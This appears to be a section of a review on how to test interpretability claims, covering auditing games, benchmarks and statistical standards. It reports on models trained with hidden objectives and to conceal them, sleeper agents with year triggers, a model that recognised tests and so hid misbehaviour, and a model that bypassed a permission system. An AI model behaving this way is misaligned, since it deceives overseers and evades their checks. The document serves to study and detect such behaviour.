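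The improvement doesn't seem to come from a model's special access to its own workings. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on data about Qwen3 8B, and vice versa, each model predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. Training models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims were often wrong.

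### Auditing games

Activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs had all done well in auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden objective and investigators try to find it. In the best-known game, published in 2025, Marks and colleagues gave a model documents about supposed errors in reward models, which score a model's responses during training. They then trained it to exploit these errors, such as by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four teams of human investigators found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*.

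AuditBench replaces the human teams with an agent so that researchers can repeat the game many times. It uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a preference for Russia's interests. The four versions with the same behaviour differ in whether the model learned it from example conversations or from documents describing it, and in whether its training not to confess was milder or stronger. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, succeeds if any of its ten final guesses is right.

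With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool had a helper model write many varied texts for the target to continue, which raised success to 58.0% without access to the target's internals. For models with the milder training, tools that read or changed activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% if the models had learned from documents, but made little difference if they had learned from conversations. For models with the stronger training, these tools lowered success by three to four points.

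Even the gain on the easier models may be partly overfitting. Sheshadri and colleagues refined their tools on 12 of the 56 models, all with the milder training, and included these 12 in the published results. Their main example of a helpful SAE uses one of them, a model that had learned from documents to be sceptical of AI regulation. The SAE raised the agent's success on this model from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16. But refining the tools on these models can't be the whole explanation, because half of the 12 had learned from conversations, and the tools barely helped on average with models trained that way.

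Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got a better result on a version of the reward-model game. Agents with an NLA could find the hidden objective without seeing the model's training data, which they could not reliably do with earlier tools. SAEs did not reliably help. But the researchers already knew the objective, and they trained the NLA on a layer where earlier work had found a related feature. Explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer didn't refer to reward models. An auditor who didn't know the objective would not have this information to help choose the right layer.

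Success in these games may also not carry over to ordinary behaviour. Fine-tuning a model to keep a secret can leave a concept in its activations that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, such as a parameter name, so there is nothing unusual to find.

### Agents that may remember the answer

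Interpretability agents can also be tested on whether they reproduce published findings. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked what each component does. The agent could design its own prompts, patch activations and inspect attention patterns, and it made about 14 tool calls for each. GPT-5 then judged which of the published descriptions best matched the agent's. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than the same model given a fixed set of results and a single attempt.

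The researchers then asked Claude what it knew about the indirect-object circuit, without letting it run any experiments. It listed the circuit's attention heads by number and described their roles. During the experiments, it had never mentioned recognising the task and had mostly avoided the original paper's terms, so the researchers could easily have missed that it already knew the circuit. For another circuit, it guessed much of the published algorithm from the task alone. A held-out set of prompts wouldn't help, because Claude may have learned the answer before the test began.

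To find out how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Its accuracy hardly fell until about 70% of the mixture was shuffled, either because the agent was remembering or because it could still detect the pattern despite the noise. Beyond that point its accuracy fell sharply, so memory can't fully explain the agent's accuracy.

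The published answers can also be wrong. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in Pythia 160M as attending to the previous token, but in 150 ordinary texts it attended most to that token only 42% of the time. An agent that correctly rejected this description would therefore lose marks.

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads that an agent groups together do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. The experts' groups scored well above random ones on this test, and the agent's groups usually scored in between. The test checks only whether heads belong together, so an agent could group them correctly and still be wrong about what they do.

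### Weak tools, poor use or nothing to add?

One possible reason the tools failed to help in CHIVE is that they are imperfect. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) raised an oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance, but the improved oracle still often invented details. They also warn that an oracle can reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that, in which case its answer provides no more information than the transcript. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues retrained an oracle for Qwen3 8B on similar data, but it did no better on their test.

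Poor use of the tools is a common problem elsewhere. In AuditBench, agents given a text-completion tool didn't use it at all in two thirds of runs. In another case, an SAE pointed to the format of programming tests, but the agents asked general questions about coding and missed that the model was cheating on such tests. Poor tool use is a less likely explanation for CHIVE, because the researchers tried hard to improve how the predictors used the tools. For short transcripts, they supplied the NLA's description of every token so that the predictor didn't have to choose where to look, but this didn't help either.

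There is better evidence that the tools mostly repeated what the transcript already showed. Clues in the NLA's descriptions predicted whether a claim was true with an AUROC of 0.60, but adding them to the predictions from the transcript raised the AUROC by only 0.001. Opus's predictions from the transcript could still have been better, since the trained Qwen models beat Opus by 0.015 and 0.033 on the full set of claims, before the researchers removed those with vague causes. Nobody knows how much better, because some results may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

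The test also favours methods that rely on text, because every behaviour in it depends on something that an edit to the prompt can change. In a commentary published with *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the paper's authors calls the test fair and counts the result as evidence against the tools, but says it doesn't test the strongest case for interpretability, which is answering questions that are hard to settle from behaviour. For example, researchers may want to know whether a model refrained from serious harm only because it suspected a test, but it is hard to write a realistic prompt that offers the model a chance to kill someone.

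Developers already use these tools for such questions in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. One card stated that a model had regarded its bypass of a permission system as legitimate. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the system had it not regarded the bypass as legitimate, which is a prediction about a case nobody ran. They advise treating causal claims based on these tools only as suggestive evidence, and note that most case studies in system cards don't report what a reader would have concluded from the transcript alone.

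## What tests should an interpretability claim pass before it is relied on?

Interpretability results now appear in safety reports, so readers have to decide how far to trust them. Showing that refusal can be detected from a particular layer requires different evidence from showing how the model refuses.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The lowest rung is association, where two things vary together. The middle rung is intervention, where changing one thing changes another on average. The top rung is counterfactuals, where changing one thing would have changed another in a particular case. Evidence from one rung doesn't establish a claim on a higher one. The table applies the ladder to the paper's example, a model's refusal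 of harmful requests.

| Claim | Evidence | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal is decodable from this layer | A probe predicts refusals on held-out prompts | Whether the model uses the information |
| Changing this activation changes refusal | Refusals become more or less frequent after the change | Whether other parts do the same job, and what happens with new jailbreaks |
| A given change would have made the model refuse this jailbroken prompt | The model refuses when run on that prompt with the change | What happens on any other prompt |

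None of this evidence shows that a researcher has found the model's refusal mechanism. That claim also implies that nothing else in the network causes refusals and that the explanation holds on untested prompts.

Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable, which seems too pessimistic for claims about a single prompt. Researchers can run a network on the same prompt with and without a change to one activation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that experiments on networks are perfectly reproducible and that researchers can intervene at any point. Researchers still have to specify what stays fixed, such as whether later layers may react to the change. Generalizing from one prompt to all prompts is harder. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation's faithfulness only relative to a distribution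 of data, so a claim about "the mechanism" has to state which inputs it covers before anyone can test it.

Some uses, such as detecting misbehaviour, require only that a signal predict what the model does. In a 2024 experiment described by Barez and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when their input contains a trigger, such as a particular year. They averaged the models' activations separately over short dialogues in which the assistant answers "yes" and "no" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. The difference between the two averages gave a direction that detected triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. A detector like this can work whether or not the model uses the direction. It still needs testing on other kinds of misbehaviour, because triggered and ordinary inputs produced unusually distinct activations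 in these models.

### How often claims outrun the evidence

Joshi and colleagues also audited 186 claims from 50 papers. Claude Opus 4.5 placed the method behind each claim and the claim's wording on the ladder. Activation patching counted as an intervention, while "the circuit" counted as a top-rung claim because it implies that there is only one. The wording was on a higher rung than the method in 53.5% of the 185 claims with valid scores. Most of these claims were one rung too high, but 12.4% of the total were two rungs too high, such as claims that probing results show what a model "encodes". The average rate of overclaiming was 64% in papers on finding circuits and 35% in applied papers.

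People defined the rungs and reviewed the worked examples but did little of the rating. They also set up a check of 43 claims against the original papers, which found errors in 16% of them, mostly about where in the paper a claim appeared. Seven language models then rated all 186 claims again. The share of claims they judged to outrun the evidence ranged from 34% to 66%, and Opus 4.5 itself gave 42% with a fixed prompt. All seven models agreed on only 48% of the claims. Joshi and colleagues give a range of 47% to 54% by reclassifying 12 claims whose wording may be mere convention, but the differences between models suggest much more uncertainty than that.

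Joshi and colleagues also treat "encodes" inconsistently. Their audit puts the word on the top rung, but their checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. By the checklist's standard, a probing paper that uses the word does not overclaim. The audit also puts hedged claims, such as "may encode", on the same rung as unhedged ones. The audit is reasonable evidence that researchers use causal words loosely, but, as Joshi and colleagues stress, it does not measure how many of those researchers' findings are wrong.

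The checklist is useful whatever the exact rate is. Authors who use it state what they measured, which rungs their method and their claim are on, which alternative explanations remain, what they varied to test robustness, and where the claim stops applying.

### Testing one claim from start to finish

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a model's activations and believes that it tracks deception. The data are 3,000 transcripts built from 60 scenarios, with 25 honest and 25 deceptive responses in each. A sound procedure would have seven steps:

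1. Write down the claim, its range and the result that would refute it. For example: "In this version of the model, the average score along this direction separates lies from honest answers with an AUROC of at least 0.95, in English conversations of up to 10,000 tokens, for concealment and false denial."
2. Divide the scenarios into 36 for exploration, 12 for selection and 12 for a locked test.
3. Use the exploration set freely to read transcripts, train probes and look for errors.
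4. Use the selection set to choose the layer, the probe and the threshold, and record every candidate tried.
5. Prepare shifted test sets, and lock part of each.
6. Run a control task, a random-network baseline and some simple rival methods.
7. Fix every remaining choice, open the locked sets once, and report the result whatever it is.

The first step makes the claim falsifiable. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) requires any interpretability claim used to evaluate a model to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The claim "this direction is related to deception" is hard to falsify because almost any result would be consistent with it.

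In the second step, the researcher splits the data by scenario rather than by individual transcript. If a random 20% of the transcripts went into the test set, the chance that none of a given scenario's 50 transcripts would land there is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. Almost every scenario would then appear in both the training and test sets, and the probe could score well by using scenario details from its training data. Texts that share a topic, source or prompt template should also be kept in the same set, as should the honest and deceptive versions of a single prompt, and texts that one language model wrote in one style.

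Dividing the data this way also shows how little independent evidence there is. If results within a scenario are correlated, n transcripts are worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where m is the number of transcripts per scenario and ρ is the correlation. The locked test has 600 transcripts, 50 per scenario. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 24. Writing more scenarios would therefore help much more than collecting more responses to each one.

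The shifted sets should include changes that ought not to matter, such as a new writing style, longer conversations or another topic. They should also separate deception from whatever usually comes with it, for example by including truthful answers from a model told to lie and lies from a model that was not told to. Researchers should leave at least one kind of shift out of exploration. Otherwise, they can keep adding training data until every shifted set resembles the training set, and the test no longer measures transfer.

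Because whole scenarios are held out, the control task can't assign random labels to scenarios. The researcher could instead assign the labels to character names or system prompt phrases that recur in the test data. For the random baseline, the researcher repeats the whole search on networks with random weights, which requires a record of what the search included. The simple methods used for comparison should include a classifier that counts words and a language model that reads the transcript. If counting words achieves an AUROC of 0.94, a probe that scores 0.95 gives little reason to look inside the network.

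If the claim fails the locked test, the researcher can add the test's scenarios to the exploration set and revise the claim, but the revised claim needs a new locked test.

All of this tests a claim about association. If the researcher wants to say that the model uses the direction when it deceives, the next step is to remove the direction and see whether the model deceives less. Barez and colleagues describe a method called amnesic probing, which replaces an activation h with

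h̃ = h − (hᵀw / ‖w‖²) w,

where w is the probe's direction. The new activation scores zero along w and is otherwise unchanged. As a baseline, the researcher should remove other directions along which the activations vary about as much, because a direction chosen purely at random usually carries very little of the variation. Even if the model lies just as often after the removal, it may still normally use the direction, since another part of the network could do the same job.

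### What zero false alarms can show

The locked test contains 300 honest responses. Suppose the detector flags none of them. If its true false-alarm rate is p and the responses are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The researcher can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the detector's false-alarm rate is below about 1%. A company that screened a million honest responses a day could still get nearly 10,000 false alarms. To lower the 1% limit to 0.01%, the researcher would have to test the detector on about 30,000 independent honest responses and find no false alarms.

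These 300 responses are not independent, because they come from 12 scenarios. In the worst case, the detector gives the same verdict on every honest response in a scenario, so the test amounts to 12 examples. The limit is then 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or 22%.

The same calculation applies to missed lies, though examples of lies are often harder to collect. A detector that catches 30 out of 30 independent lies may still miss up to 9.5% of them. Both limits also assume that future conversations are the same kind as the test conversations.

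### Published standards

Méloux and colleagues propose repeating the search for a circuit on at least 100 resampled datasets and calling the circuit stable only if the average overlap between pairs of the resulting circuits is above 0.8. To exceed that threshold, two circuits with 100 edges each would have to share at least 89 of them. Méloux and colleagues call the threshold tentative, and their own resampled circuits fell well short of it.

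The instability they found is a good reason to report overlap, but a threshold of 0.8 doesn't show whether a circuit is right. Two working circuits can fall below it if the network has interchangeable edges, and the circuits for people and things met it but failed on new prompts. Méloux and colleagues also recommend varying the strength of the intervention. When they corrupted GPT-2 small's input with different amounts of noise, the selected edges changed, and the overlap between circuits varied most at an amplitude of about 0.2. A circuit found at only one noise level could therefore depend on that level.

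Preregistration means publishing the claim, the tests and the pass marks before seeing the results. The audit by Joshi and colleagues is a small example of why this helps. They decided in advance to count agreement between the models as substantial if it was above 0.6 on a standard scale. The models reached 0.66 when rating methods but only 0.56 when rating the wording of claims, so the paper reports that the second rating missed the threshold. If they hadn't set the threshold in advance, they could easily have described 0.56 as good agreement.

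Preregistration guarantees less in interpretability than in medicine, because a researcher with an open model can often run the whole experiment in an afternoon and register it afterwards. A registration is more convincing if the test data or the model doesn't exist at the time of registration, or if someone else holds the data.

With a private test set, like the one behind the MIB leaderboard, someone other than the researcher holds the data. The holder has to limit the number of submissions, because a researcher who submits 50 versions and publishes the best is using the test set to choose among them, even without seeing it. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking the data for flaws. For example, they couldn't notice if every dangerous prompt in the set were a question.

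A claim that is true of one model may also be false of another. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways in which a mechanism could match across models: it could do the same job, emerge at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, connect to similar components, or occupy a similar region of the space of weights. Trott examined timing and depth for attention heads that attend to the previous token, in four sizes of Pythia with nine random seeds each. These heads tended to emerge at around 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in all four sizes. Their location varied more, and in the smallest model they usually formed in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed.

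Attention to the previous token followed very similar curves during training, with an average correlation of 0.95 between models of different sizes. This agreement on timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two curves that start low, rise at about the same time and level off will correlate strongly. Trott measured where the heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions. The models also shared an architecture and training data, and Trott presents the study as an easy case that any theory of generality should be able to handle.

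How general a claim needs to be depends on its use. A detector built for one deployed model doesn't have to work on any other, but a general claim that deception probes work needs evidence from several models. If a company moves a detector to its next model, it has to test the detector again.

Barez and colleagues propose a broader protocol with five parts:

- whether importance scores match the measured effects of interventions
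- how much of the behaviour the explanation covers
- whether the result is stable
- whether the parts it names are necessary, sufficient and specific
- whether it helps people understand or predict the model

They admit that their pass marks may lack a theoretical basis. The measure of specificity, for example, divides an intervention's effect on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and on a set of control behaviours. An intervention that changes deception by 0.4 and each control behaviour by 0.1 has a specificity of 0.8 with one control and 0.4 with six. A minimum score is therefore meaningless unless everyone uses the same controls.

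The table separates the evidence for each practice from the choices it leaves to judgement.

| Practice | Evidence for it | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out whole templates, topics and sources | Probes and circuits have passed on familiar templates and failed on new ones | What counts as a new template |
| Use a control task or a random network | Some methods score well on random labels or random weights | Which control to use, and how large the margin should be |
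| Report overlap across resamples | Circuits change when the prompts are resampled | The 0.8 threshold |
| Preregister | The bias from choosing after seeing results is well established, but few interpretability studies have tried this remedy | How much detail to fix in advance |
| Use a private test set | It prevents direct fitting to the test data | Who holds it, and how many attempts to allow |
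| Test several models | Timing was consistent and location less so for one simple kind of head | Which models the claim should cover |

### Judging methods by practical tasks

Another approach is to test whether an explanation is useful instead of whether it is correct. Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), after giving up the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks. The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, which stand in for a larger goal and have an objective result. A proxy task is good enough if success at it would convince the researchers that they had made progress on that goal.

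The team reached this view partly through its work on SAEs. It spent much of 2024 making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately at a given level of sparsity, but couldn't say what a smaller error meant in practice. It learned more by testing predictions about tasks, such as the prediction that SAE probes would transfer better to new kinds of data, which proved mostly false. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also recommends trying simple methods such as prompting and probing before designing new ones.

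Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. The result was useful even without fully explaining how the model recognises a test.

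It still relied on a causal claim, because the result reveals hidden misbehaviour only if the subtraction reduced the model's suspicion and didn't simply make it behave worse. Subtracting other directions of the same length would help distinguish these two effects. Joshi and colleagues object more generally that success at a proxy task is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would work on the proxy but fail on the goal. Researchers can overfit a proxy task like any other dataset. But it does measure something people want, and a method that can't beat a simple prompt on it has failed, regardless of its other scores.

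### Proofs that cover every input

A proof can avoid the problem of unseen data. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others published formal proofs about a small transformer trained to find the largest number in a list. Each proof guarantees a minimum accuracy for the model over all possible inputs. The Alignment Research Center, which supported the work, discusses it in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024).

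The longest proof about a network's accuracy checks every input and gives the exact figure. The shortest shows only that the accuracy is at least 0%. The proofs in between use an understanding of the network to avoid checking every case. A better understanding allows a shorter proof of the same guarantee, or a stronger guarantee from a proof of the same length. A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the proof has to be valid for the actual weights.

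Checking every input soon becomes impossible. There are about 17 million lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, but about 10^4,699 texts of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. ARC doubts that proofs shorter than a full check will work for large networks either. A proof has to account for every way parts of the network might interact, including ways that have nothing to do with the behaviour. A shorter proof includes exact calculations for fewer of these interactions and has to use the worst case for the rest, so its guarantee is weaker.

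It is also hard to prove that a pattern is absent. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though it would be very surprising if they weren't. A proof about deception would also need a formal definition of deception that covers every possible conversation.

ARC's alternative, a heuristic explanation, assumes that parts of a network are unrelated unless someone has identified a connection. This gives a best estimate instead of a guarantee, and the estimate may change when someone finds more structure. On the model that finds the largest number, ARC's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven limits were.

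### Charging an explanation for its length

Without the discipline of a proof, a heuristic explanation could include any number of convenient details. ARC therefore proposes surprise accounting, which measures an explanation in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The example is a logic circuit that takes eight true-or-false inputs and always outputs TRUE. Its two halves read the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs could have given either output, so the behaviour has 256 bits of surprise. The table shows what happens as someone notices more of the circuit's structure.

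| What the explanation includes | Its own cost | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so noting the gate takes one bit and saves almost 150. The NOT gates follow a pattern that makes the two halves of the circuit tend to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE to 78%. Describing that pattern takes 15 bits and saves barely more than 15, so by itself it is hardly worth including. But together with the pattern of AND and OR gates, it shows that one half is the exact negation of the other, so one of them is always TRUE and the output is too.

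This penalises overfitting directly. A table of all 256 outputs would leave no surprise, but it would take 256 bits to write down, so it would be no better than having no explanation. Causal scrubbing, by contrast, would give the table a perfect score. Counting bits could also show whether the special treatment of quotation marks and full stops in the revised induction hypothesis removes more bits of surprise than it adds to the length of the explanation.

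The main difficulty is deciding how many bits to count for each part of an explanation. The OR gate counts as one bit if AND and OR seemed equally likely beforehand, but there is no obvious way to count the bits in "this head copies names". In the LessWrong discussion of *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, one of the researchers wrote that much of the accounting remained "somewhat ambiguous or informal". A short explanation may also describe a shortcut, as a probe's short code can.

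ARC hopes eventually to find explanations by gradient descent, alongside a model's training. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* (2025) describes a more limited current goal of predicting properties of a network's outputs at least as accurately as sampling does. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director says the plan to detect misalignment this way is an ambitious bet.

### The cost to exploratory work

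Strict tests take data, computing time and researchers' attention. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating all five parts of their protocol could require too many resources in a large study. If every early observation had to pass such tests, researchers might stop reporting oddities that later prove important. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes the related argument that constant attention to practical impact steers people away from the curiosity behind major scientific advances.

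The objection holds for exploration but not for a claim that someone wants to rely on. A researcher can publish a promising direction after looking at 50 transcripts, as long as the paper presents it as a hypothesis and says how it was found. Joshi and colleagues say that their checklist isn't meant to discourage exploratory work, and the Google DeepMind team still recommends curiosity-driven projects if researchers check regularly that the projects are making progress. The locked test can wait until a developer wants to use the direction as a safeguard, when the work of testing is small compared with the harm a faulty safeguard could do.

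### Behaviour that no model has shown

Dividing data carefully doesn't help if the relevant data don't exist. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

If a model starts to misbehave only after a certain point, testers who sample its behaviour before then would see nothing wrong, however many samples they took. Hilton, a researcher at ARC, argues that failures too rare to find by sampling can become much more likely when conditions change, and that methods that look inside the network are more promising for estimating such risks. His team's language-model experiments used transformers with only one to four layers.

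The evidence for a deception detector has the same gap, because nobody has a confirmed case of a highly capable model strategically concealing its goals. Without such cases to count, we can't calculate a limit like the 1% from 300 honest responses.

Researchers can still set up a fair test by publishing a detector's weights, threshold and predictions now, then running it unchanged when someone discovers a new kind of deception or releases a new model. If the new model has different activations, they would have to fix the training recipe in advance instead of the weights. A series of such tests would show how often detectors work on kinds of deception that their designers hadn't seen. The results would be better evidence than another held-out set, although a model capable of strategic concealment might differ from every case tested.
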